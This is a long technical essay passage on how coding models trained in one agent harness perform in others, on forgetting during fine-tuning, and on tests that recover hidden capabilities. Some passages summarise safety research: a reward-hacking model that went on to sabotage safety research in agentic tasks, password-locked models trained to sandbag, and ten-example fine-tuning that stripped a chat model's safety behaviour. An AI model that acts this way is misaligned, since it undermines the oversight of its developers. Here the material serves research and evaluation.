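| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Thangarajah and colleagues write that every fine-tuned model "degrades" in at least one harness that it did not train in, meaning that it scores lower there than in OpenHands. But 15 of the 16 scores were higher than those of the base models, which serve as the older models in this comparison. Most of the gains outside OpenHands were smaller than the gains in it, but not all. For example, SWE-Lego trained on OpenHands sessions and improved most in mini-SWE-agent, the harness that resembles OpenHands least.

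The only score below its base model is SWE-Lego's 8.4% in OpenCode. The drop of 10 points is nearly five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. SWE-Lego wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser could not read, and most of its attempts contained no usable action. The model could still fix bugs, since it solved 37.6% of the same tasks in mini-SWE-agent, where it only had to write shell commands. Fine-tuning therefore made the model worse in one harness and better in others. The failure in OpenCode was much more basic than the one in Pi, where the harness could read the calls and the model could retry.

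Two of the models, SERA and Nex-N1, at first failed completely in Claude Code. They had been trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens, which conflicted with a fixed setting in Claude Code, so their requests produced errors. The researchers extended the models' limits and reported the scores from the new runs. Without this fix, a tester would have recorded two total failures and might have blamed the training.

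The main evidence *DCAS* gives for harness-specific adaptation is that the fine-tuned models' scores vary more across the harnesses than the base models' do. This is true in percentage points, with a gap between the best and worst harness of 21 points for Qwen3-32B and 28 to 44 points for the three models built on it. But a model that solves only 8% of the tasks in its worst harness has little room to do worse, and the same odds ratio gives a larger gap in points when scores are nearer 50%.

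In odds, the picture is less uniform:

| Model | Odds of success in the best harness, as a multiple of the worst |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 4.7 |
| SWE-Lego | 12.1 |
| SERA | 3.3 |
| Nex-N1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 2.3 |
| Nebius | 3.9 |

SERA's scores vary less than its base model's on this scale. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, which is too small to show that training made SERA less sensitive to the harness, but there is no longer evidence that training made it more sensitive. SWE-Lego's large figure comes entirely from the unreadable calls in OpenCode. Without that harness, its ratio falls to 1.8, while its base model's stays at 4.7. Nebius supports the argument best.

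The OpenHands column is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers used published scores for the fine-tuned models there and did not reproduce them. Without that column, SERA's scores span 9.4 points and its base model's span 15.2, so the argument fails for SERA in percentage points too.

Thangarajah and colleagues think differences in how the harnesses handle planning explain much of the gap. Claude Code and OpenCode can have the model write a plan before it changes any code. OpenHands spreads planning through the work, and mini-SWE-agent has no planning structure. To measure how much plans matter, the researchers ran another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, in Claude Code and changed only the source of its plan. It solved 42.8% of the tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

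The last figure mostly shows that help from a stronger model is useful. The planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code, so its plan may well have contained most of the diagnosis. When Nebius and Nex-N1 wrote their own plans in Claude Code and OpenCode, they gained only about 2 points. The researchers also say that the 15-point gain exceeds the drops between harnesses, but the drop is more than 15 points in seven of the twelve comparisons with OpenHands. They acknowledge that harnesses also differ in tool schemas, parsers and context handling, and that their experiment does not isolate the effect of planning.

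Their training experiment is more informative, because they ran the model in other harnesses both before and after. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 576 successful sessions that another model, GLM-4.7, had produced in Claude Code. Each session contained a plan and the work that followed it:

| Harness | Before, no plan | After, no plan | Before, own plan | After, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
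| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

Training in Claude Code improved every score, by 8 to 10 points in Claude Code and by 2 to 5 points in the other two harnesses. Each of these gains has a standard error of about 3 points, so only those in Claude Code are individually clear of the noise. *DCAS* reports gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points for the other two harnesses, but those figures compare the trained model given a plan with the untrained model given none.

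Before training, the model scored 3 points higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code. Afterwards, without a plan, it scored 5 points higher in Claude Code. Someone who tested only the trained model could easily conclude that training had harmed its performance in OpenCode, even though its score there had risen slightly.

The researchers see the gains in other harnesses as evidence that the model learned a general planning skill, but the gains might equally come from training on 576 successful repairs. A second version, trained only on the planning phases, did about as well in Claude Code without a plan (53.8%), which gives the planning explanation some support. The researchers did not train a version on the repair work alone, so we can't tell whether that would have helped just as much. The full version also scored 54.6% in a newer release of Claude Code, but the researchers did not run the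 untrained model there, so part of that score could come from improvements to the harness.

Training in one harness has produced much larger gaps in other experiments. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* summarises a study by Orchard's developers, who fine-tuned one model on sessions from mini-SWE-agent and another on sessions from OpenHands, then tested both models in both harnesses. The models solved 53.5–57.9% of the tasks in the harness they had trained in, but only 19.0–28.0% in the other one. A better harness or a better model can't explain this, because each model did well in its own harness and badly in the other. The summary doesn't give the starting model's scores, so it's unclear whether training in one harness reduced performance in the other or only improved it less.

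The Qwen Team found that models trained on OpenHands sessions did poorly in SWE-agent, another coding harness, but training on SWE-agent sessions transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The team attributes this to OpenHands being highly specialised for software engineering tasks. If so, transfer depends on which harnesses are used in training as well as how many.

Reinforcement learning in a single harness raises a model's scores in that harness, but few experiments test the model in others. Du and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in each of three harnesses and tested each copy in the harness it was trained in. The share of tasks solved rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. These figures don't show whether a model trained in one harness improved in another.

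Du and colleagues did compare another company's model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, with its base model in all three harnesses. It gained 3.4 points in Claude Code, the harness in which its developers report its results, and 4.2 in OpenCode, but lost 0.4 in OpenHands. Du and colleagues take the loss in OpenHands as a sign that a gain in one harness may not carry over to another. But 0.4 points is two tasks out of 500, and the difference between the changes in Claude Code and OpenHands is smaller than its standard error. The model also gained more in OpenCode than in Claude Code, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of adaptation to one harness.

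How much a model gains from training in a harness can depend heavily on how well it already performs there. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* reports that a project called Polar trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four harnesses and tested it in the same harness each time. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and only 0.6 in Qwen Code. Qwen Code comes from the same company as the model, so earlier training may already have adapted the model to it, leaving less to learn. This is speculative without the starting scores, but if it is right, a small gain in a harness from the model's own developer can be a sign of earlier adaptation.

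A model can also adapt to a kind of task, which is hard to distinguish from adapting to a harness if the task and the harness change together. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested public models whose developers had trained them on sessions of fixing reported bugs. In the new tests, the models had to write, complete or repair single functions, mostly in Django, the software project that supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They worked without any harness and did little or no better than their base models. An unfamiliar harness can't explain that result, so when a model improves on one benchmark but not on a different benchmark in a different harness, the tasks are as likely a reason as the harness.

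### Models trained in several harnesses

If training in one harness teaches a model that harness's conventions, training in several might teach it to follow whatever conventions it is given. The Qwen Team tested this for tool-call formats only, training models on different numbers of tool-call templates while keeping the amount of data and the rest of the recipe the same. A template sets how the prompt describes the tools, how the model writes a call and how the results are returned. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates.

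This is one of the few experiments to change only one part of a harness. The report's text doesn't give the size of the effect, and the benchmark counts solved tasks, so a higher score could reflect fewer malformed calls or something else. In the team's own test of how well the finished Qwen3-Coder-Next model followed the formats of five harnesses, it scored between 83% and 98%. These scores may overstate the model's ability, because the team had used internal tests to guide its training. One of the templates lets a model write long pieces of code without JSON's escaping, and that escaping may contribute to the errors in Pi.

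Training on varied data doesn't guarantee similar gains across harnesses. Nex-N1 was trained on sessions in many formats, but in the DCAS tests it gained about 28 points in Claude Code and only about 8 in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* studies whether it matters if training compares attempts across harnesses or only within each one. The researchers collected 5,543 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 183 programming tasks in four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They trained two versions of the model on the same attempts. For one version, they calculated each advantage only from attempts at the same task in the same harness. For the other, they pooled the attempts from all four harnesses.

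Whether attempts are pooled across harnesses or grouped separately affects what the model can learn about harnesses. Suppose that every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and fails in Aider. With separate groups, all attempts in a group get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. In a pooled group, the OpenHands attempts have positive advantages and the Aider attempts negative ones, so training reinforces whatever the model did in OpenHands, including habits that make sense only there. In practice, a simple classifier that saw only an attempt's pooled advantage could guess its harness about 4.5 percentage points more often than chance, while separate advantages gave no detectable improvement over chance.

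In practice, both versions ended up close to the model they had started from:

| | Separate groups | Pooled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the four training harnesses | +0.48 points | +0.77 points |
| Change in a held-out harness | −0.03 points | +0.13 points |

Neither change in the held-out harness, a minimal one built for the study, is distinguishable from zero. The gain of 0.77 points is uncertain because its interval includes zero after correction for multiple comparisons. By contrast, the average score was 7.13 points higher in the best training harness (OpenHands, 9.27%) than in the worst (Aider, 2.14%).

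The gains may have transferred to the held-out harness without being detected. With eight attempts per task, the test in that harness had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 1 point. The gains in the training harnesses were smaller than that, so the test would probably have missed them even if they had transferred in full.

The training may also have been too light to teach the model many habits. The researchers sorted its actions into types, such as searching, editing and testing, and compared how often it used each. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the mix of actions differed at least 59 times as much between harnesses as between the starting model and the pooled version in the same harness. Every trained version had learned from all four harnesses, so the researchers could not compare them with a version trained in only one to see what the variety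 added. The model also solved so few tasks in any harness that the findings may not apply to stronger models.

An experiment called OpenForgeRL, which the same paper summarises, does include a single-harness version. A model trained only in a harness called ZeroClaw improved by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex, so training in one harness helped a little in the others, as it did in DCAS. A model trained in all three harnesses improved by 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 points in Codex. But this comparison didn't test the three-harness model in a harness it hadn't trained in, so its larger gains could come from practice in OpenClaw and Codex rather than from a more general ability to adapt.

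Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBandit*, found the clearest sign that training in several harnesses can make a model worse in a new one. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,000 assistant tasks. One version used a mixture of attempts from OpenClaw and Codex, and another a mixture from six harnesses. For a third, a program called HarnessBandit chose one of the six harnesses at each step. The researchers tested all the versions on new tasks in OpenClaw, then on a different set of new tasks in a held-out harness:

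| Version | Average score in OpenClaw | Average score in the held-out harness | Tasks passed in all three trials, held-out harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.330 | 0.534 | 43 of 161 |
| Two-harness mixture | 0.493 | 0.490 | 32 of 161 |
| Six-harness mixture | 0.331 | 0.510 | 35 of 161 |
| HarnessBandit | 0.506 | 0.556 | 43 of 161 |

The model trained on the two-harness mixture improved greatly in one of its training harnesses but fell below the untrained model in the held-out one. Harmful harness-specific adaptation would produce this result. But the two tests also used different tasks, and Shibaev and colleagues found that training on one kind of task may not help with another. Running the second set of tasks in OpenClaw would have distinguished between the two explanations. The drop from 43 tasks to 32 is also only about one and a half standard errors, and the researchers trained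 each version once.

The result for the model trained in six harnesses is harder to trust. Although its training included OpenClaw, it did no better there than the untrained model, and it scored zero on every writing task. Wei and colleagues don't take the zeros as proof that it couldn't write, and a fault in the test seems at least as likely.

HarnessBandit picks a harness using two measurements. The first is the average size of the advantages, which is near zero when all attempts at a task have the same result and there is little to learn. The second is the cosine between the change that training on attempts in one harness would make to the model's weights and the recent changes from the other harnesses. The cosine is 1 when the changes point in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

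These cosines mostly stayed near zero, with periods above and below it. This could mean that learning from one harness didn't consistently help or hurt the others, but it could also be noise. Each step used only a small batch of tasks, and changes based on small batches are noisy enough to look unrelated even when they come from the same harness. The plots only compare different harnesses with each other, so they don't show how much of the apparent disagreement is noise.

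Large developers have also begun to train in several harnesses at once, including other companies'. DeepSeek (2026) reports training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reinforcement learning across several versions of Claude Code, and across a group of OpenCode, Pi and two modes of its own harness. It then merged models from different runs and used the result to start new runs. Scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, improved as this training went on. DeepSeek measured them in the harnesses it was training in, so they don't show how well the model would do in an unfamiliar one.

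Because of this training, Pi can't serve as a held-out harness for V4.1-Flash. The training may also help explain why Liu and Han found a large gain over the previous version in OpenCode but none in mini-SWE-agent, which DeepSeek doesn't name among its training harnesses. The small gain they found in Claude Code fits this explanation less well, unless the previous version had already been trained in it.

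### Safety training in chat and in agentic tasks

Safety training in one setting can also fail to carry over to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, such as trying to sabotage safety research while working in Claude Code. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in tests that resembled chats, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. The experiment compares chat with agentic work, not one coding harness with another, but the same gap could make a newer model look safer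 than its predecessor in a chat test even if it takes more harmful actions when a harness gives it tools.

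## Whether the older behaviour can be recovered

A newer model that no longer does something may have lost the ability, or may still have it but do something else instead. With a finished model, the practical way to find out is to try to restore the behaviour by changing the prompt or training the model a little further. In Ronacher's results for Pi, Opus 4.8 made no invalid edit calls in fresh sessions, so it can write Pi's format. It may have become less reliable at doing so late in a long session.

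*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the capability themselves. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. One reasonable prompt that works is therefore enough to show that a model has the capability, but failures can't show that the capability is gone, because a better prompt might exist.

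### Evidence of real loss

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, and training on a new task adjusts them only to reduce errors on that task. Older skills can deteriorate as a result. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the 1980s. When the new training teaches a model to follow human preferences, they call the loss the "alignment tax".

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how much forgetting ordinary post-training causes. They compared almost 30 trained models with their starting points on 12 benchmarks, question by question. An average can hide losses, since a model that gains 15 questions in a hundred and loses 8 simply appears to have improved by 7. They also subtracted the losses that guessing would produce. If accuracy on questions with *k* options is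 *a* before training and *b* after, the expected share of lucky guesses that turn into errors is

(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

For a fall from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, this comes to 2% of all questions.

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and factual knowledge, but improved performance in mathematics. Some of the apparent forgetting was only a change in how the models answered. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, or gave a number instead of the letter of an option, so their scores depended on how the test extracted the answer. GPT-4's code fences caused the same scoring problem in 2023.

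A model can also forget while training on a fixed set of tasks. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, point out that tasks the model always solves give reinforcement learning no signal, so the model can get worse at them while it learns from others. To isolate this effect, they saved the successful attempts from reinforcement learning runs and fine-tuned fresh copies of the starting model on them, one with the attempts in their original order and another with the attempts shuffled.

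They split each copy's improvement into two parts. The attained gain is how far each problem's success rate rose at its best, and the unrecovered loss is how far it had fallen from that best by the end. For a small Llama model trained on programming, the results were:

| Order of training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final success rate | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
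| Original | 41.8 points | 12.4 points | 53.2% | 71.2% |
| Shuffled | 37.5 points | 4.3 points | 57.0% | 77.6% |

Both copies had learned from the same attempts, so only the order could account for the difference. The last column is a crude test of recovery, because a model that finds a solution once in 64 attempts can still produce it, whereas a model that never finds it may have lost the ability. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced the unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject tested.

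An older version of a model can sometimes succeed at tasks the newer one now fails. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that beat their base model overall but fail many questions the base model had answered correctly. Drawing answers from several versions saved during training recovered many of the lost solutions. This is useful, but because earlier versions contributed answers, it doesn't show that the final model still has the ability. Switching from Opus 4.8 back to Opus 4.7 has the same limitation as a test of what Opus 4.8 can do.

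### Forgetting as a wrong guess about the task

A language model infers from its prompt what kind of task it faces. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data without erasing the model's older skills. If so, rewording a prompt to look less like the fine-tuning data should bring those skills back, and it did in their experiments.

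Making Pi's edit tool look less like Claude Code's could help test this idea. The change should reduce errors if Opus 4.8 partly mistakes Pi's tool for Claude Code's, but increase them if the model just does worse the less familiar a tool is.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration that a model can keep its knowledge despite a large drop in performance, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, university and employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had not seen before. Within 150 steps of this final stage, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

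To find out whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model after 150 steps, and to 96% when they retrained it at the end of the last stage. The retraining couldn't have taught the model these answers, because one invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. It must have restored the model's use of facts it still had.

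The same logic doesn't fully carry over to a tool format. Every Pi edit uses the same schema, so training a model on half of a collection of edits also teaches it the rule for the other half. Good results on the unseen half could then come from new learning rather than recovery. The same doubt applies to another of Zheng and colleagues' results, on safety. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. Relearning from scratch is unlikely with so few examples compared with the original safety training, but refusing is also simple to teach.

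In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how fast a model relearns something with how fast a model that never knew it learns it. They trained a small model on text that mixed English and French, then continued with English only. French largely disappeared from its output in fewer than 100 steps, but returning to mixed text at that point restored it almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more of English, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it did for a model trained only on English from the start. The English-only training had therefore first suppressed the model's French and later destroyed much of what supported it.

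Experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why the second process is slower. The updates that suppress a behaviour consistently push the weights in one direction, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. The later damage seems to come from random variation between updates, which partly cancels out, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, therefore doubled the time to suppression but quadrupled the time to real loss.

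A short period of fine-tuning is therefore more likely to hide a skill than to erase it, while a long one could do both. How far this applies to coding models is less certain. When Luo, Lee and colleagues trained two small Qwen coding models to use only one style of indentation or string formatting, they found the same separation only in some cases. They also studied only supervised fine-tuning, whereas much of the training in harnesses uses reinforcement learning.

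### Distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning may damage older skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using supervised fine-tuning for some and reinforcement learning for others, and tested them on unrelated skills. With reinforcement learning, the older skills barely changed as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial losses in the older skills.

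They found that forgetting tracked how far the model had moved from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x*, this is

KL = Σ π₀(*y*|*x*) log [π₀(*y*|*x*) / π(*y*|*x*)]

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give to an answer *y*, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Averaged over prompts from the new task, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language models.

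Reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point because the model learns from its own attempts. When several answers are correct, the training reinforces those the model already tends to give. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy the answers in its examples, even ones it would be unlikely to give itself. Two further experiments support this account. Reinforcement learning that used only correct attempts preserved skills about as well as the usual form, so learning from mistakes does not explain the difference. In the toy experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the model's existing behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

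For harness training, this suggests that a model practising in Claude Code would mostly strengthen ways of editing it already had. Imitating another model's sessions could do more damage, especially if the sessions are sloppy. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability while confidently predicting a different one. Ignoring the most extreme of these tokens during training greatly reduced the loss of general skills. A stray key in a recorded session could be such a token, because the model would predict a closing brace instead.

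But a small average distance from the starting model is no guarantee against an error like the one in Pi. Suppose the older model closes an edit entry correctly 99% of the time and the newer one 80% of the time, adding a stray key in the other cases. Every other token in a call of 300 tokens is equally likely under both models. The divergence for the whole call is then

0.99 ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.20) ≈ 0.18

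or about 0.0006 per token. An average over all tokens would barely register a change that breaks one edit in five.

The distance also has to be measured on the right prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the fall in a model's average reward on an old task can't exceed

*B* √(*H D* / 2)

where *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and *D* is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. In the example above, with a reward of 1 for a valid call and 0 otherwise, the limit is a fall of 30 points and the actual fall is 19. The divergence in *RL's Razor* comes from the new task's prompts, which are a good substitute only if the two tasks are similar. A developer could find that a model had hardly moved on prompts from Claude Code and still know little about its behaviour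 in Pi.

Their experiments also challenge the claim that reinforcement learning protects older skills. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and found substantial forgetting with reinforcement learning too. They argue that forgetting looked milder in earlier studies because those studies used older or very similar tasks, which the models may already have learned in their initial training. Harmon and colleagues also saw similar patterns of forgetting with both kinds of training, but they compared finished models whose training differed in many other ways.

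Other researchers agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but disagree about why. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found this advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. It mostly remained when they removed the term in the training objective that explicitly keeps a model near its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated its own new training examples at the start of each pass through the data. This suggests that the protection comes from training on the model's own output, which agrees with *RL's Razor*.

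The learning rate may matter more than either method. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies distillation, in which one model learns to match another's token probabilities. With the most common training objective, lowering the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting and reduced accuracy only a little. At equal learning rates, models trained on text they had not generated usually forgot slightly less than models trained on their own text, the opposite of what *RL's Razor* would predict. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that several studies of supervised fine-tuning used one fixed recipe, or chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task. This criticism applies more to Chen, Razin and colleagues, who tried only two learning rates when they checked whether a lower one would close the gap, than to Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the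 best trade-offs from many settings.

The link between distance and forgetting is also less regular than the toy experiment suggests. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models that had moved further forgot more after training on one dataset, but often forgot less after training on another. Each correlation comes from only six trained models. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), another small study, measured distance differently and found two models that had moved equally far, but one kept 95% of its earlier performance and the other kept 83%.

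*RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect less collateral damage from reinforcement learning than from imitation, but it doesn't rule damage out. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds for the largest models.

### How little training can restore a hidden skill

In most recovery experiments, nobody knows beforehand whether the model still has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore full performance without the password.

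Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and explaining mistakes in code. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject's performance was hidden behind a different password.

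Recovery was less reliable without good examples. Training on answers from a weaker model left performance below the locked model's hidden level, however many answers the researchers used. Reinforcement learning worked well for programming but poorly for mathematics when the locked model almost never produced a correct solution, because there was almost nothing to reward. A developer who tries to restore a lost behaviour with poor examples could easily conclude that it is permanently lost when it is still recoverable.

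These models may also be easier to unlock than models that have lost a behaviour naturally, because most of them learned the skill first and were then trained to hide it with fairly light fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, very small models that learned both together from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amounts were still small.

One example can't teach a model to program, so a model that programs well after seeing one must have known how already. This argument weakens as the number of training examples grows, because the model might be learning the skill for the first time. Even one example might teach a tool format, since a single Pi edit contains nearly everything there is to know about the format. Quick recovery of valid edits would therefore be weak evidence that the newer model had retained the older model's behaviour. A suitable control is to train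 the model for the same length of time on an invented format of similar difficulty. If it learns the invented format just as fast, the quick recovery shows only that the model learns formats quickly.

### Skills with and without a tool

Researchers can also look for a hidden ability by testing a model without a tool it was trained with. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, to answer questions about detailed images, with a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. Only Qwen3-VL had used this tool in earlier training. The reward depended only on the final answer. They tested each model on six benchmarks at 21 points during training, with the tool available and without it.

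The difference between the two scores has four parts, depending on whether the model called the tool and whether its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

| | Model calls the tool | Model sees the schema but makes no call |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right with it available | Call gain | Schema gain |
| Right without the tool, wrong with it available | Call harm | Schema harm |

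The effect of having the tool is the two gains minus the two harms. Schema harm is the least obvious of these. Describing a tool in the prompt can apparently make a model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, even if it never uses the tool. When the researchers showed the schema but prevented calls, accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. The larger drop for Qwen3-VL may partly reflect the artificial situation, since it normally calls the tool and here could not.

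During reinforcement learning with a tool, the models' accuracy without the tool rose throughout training, and this general improvement accounted for over 70% of the total change by the researchers' measure. If the training had simply overfitted the models to the tool, that accuracy should have fallen. Copies trained with no access to the tool ended up at almost the same tool-free accuracy (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL), so practising with the tool did almost no harm to the models' performance without it.

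Training also reduced the harm from the tool, mainly the harm from its schema in Qwen2.5-VL and the harm from calls in Qwen3-VL. So at least in this setting, reinforcement learning made the models less sensitive to the presence of a schema. But Ma and colleagues tested the models only with the tool used in training. A model could learn to handle one schema well and still handle a similar one badly, as Ronacher suspects happened with Pi.

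Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose during training both with and without the tool, but it rose faster without it. Its advantage from having the tool therefore shrank, which could easily be mistaken for the model getting worse at using the tool.

### What each recovery test can show

The table lists four ways of trying to bring back valid edit calls, starting with the one whose success proves least:

| Test | If the valid calls return | If they don't |
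|---|---|---|
| Strict decoding | Almost no information about the cause | The constraint is not working, or something cut the call short |
| A few steps of fine-tuning | The ability probably survived, if a control learns more slowly | The best available evidence of real loss |
| A correct example in the context | The model can follow the format with its present weights | Weak evidence of loss |
| Renaming the arguments to the native form | The names cause the error, and the model can still do the task | The names are not the main cause |

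Strict decoding comes first because, as in Ronacher's test, it removes the error whatever the cause. Even so, if the calls become valid but start to replace the wrong text, the problem extends beyond the format. With an open model, a tester can also record how often the constraint blocks the model's most likely token. This measures the model's underlying tendency to make the error, which strict decoding hides.

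Fine-tuning changes the model, so when it restores a behaviour, there is always some doubt about whether it revealed an old ability or taught a new one. A failure is more informative here than in any of the other tests. If fine-tuning with good examples and a sensible learning rate restores a behaviour no faster than it teaches that behaviour to a model that lacks it, there is little reason to think that much of the behaviour survived. For closed models such as Claude, this test is largely limited to the developer, because outsiders don't have the weights.

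Adding a correct example to the context doesn't change the model's weights, so if the model then writes valid calls for different edits, it hasn't lost the ability to follow the format. This doesn't show why it was failing before, because the example may have corrected a wrong guess about the task or just given the model something to copy. If the example doesn't help, that is only weak evidence that the ability is gone. In one test, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer multiple-choice questions badly even when the prompt contained a correctly answered example, and fine-tuning still recovered the hidden performance. In Pi, a long session usually contains valid edits already, so one more may not help much.

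Renaming comes last because it neither trains the model nor shows it a solution. For Pi, a tester would change `oldText` and `newText` to Claude Code's `old_string` and `new_string` but keep the nested list. If the newer model then stops adding stray keys, and the older one does equally well with both sets of names, the error depends on the naming convention. That is strong evidence for harness-specific adaptation and against a general loss. Since the nesting hasn't changed, it is also evidence that the difficulty of writing code inside nested JSON isn't enough to cause the error.

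Flattening the list at the same time would confound this comparison, because a flat call is both more familiar to Claude and easier to write. If renaming alone has no effect, flattening is the next step, but if that works, either difference could be the reason. Testing an invented flat format with unfamiliar names would separate the two. If the newer model also handles that format without stray keys, nesting is the more likely cause of the problem. If it succeeds only with Claude Code's own flat format, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause.

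## How to test a suspected regression

An outside evaluator cannot inspect Anthropic's training, but can run an older and a newer model under conditions that help separate the possible causes of a regression. The six steps below test Pi's edit tool this way, comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. All results for this pair are invented. The early steps need the fewest resources, and a tester who finds no difference by the third step can stop.

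### Step 1: Fix the conditions and define the error

Developers can update the model behind an API name while keeping the name the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testers should therefore use dated snapshots where the provider offers them, record the date of every run, and alternate requests between the two models so that a server change is less likely to affect only one of them.

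The provider, settings and harness version must also stay the same between tests. Vats and Golev reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and used its default settings. They warn that these defaults can change, so an exact repeat would need the same route and sampling settings. Yao and colleagues list exact harness versions, such as Claude Code 2.1.220 and Codex 0.145.0. For Pi, the tester needs a version older than 0.86.0, or a later one with strict decoding turned off.

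Thinking should be on for both models or off for both, and ideally the tester tries both settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it harmful. With thinking on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With thinking off, its behaviour shifted steadily as that share grew. Nobody knows whether thinking also hides malformed calls, but testing only one setting could miss a change.

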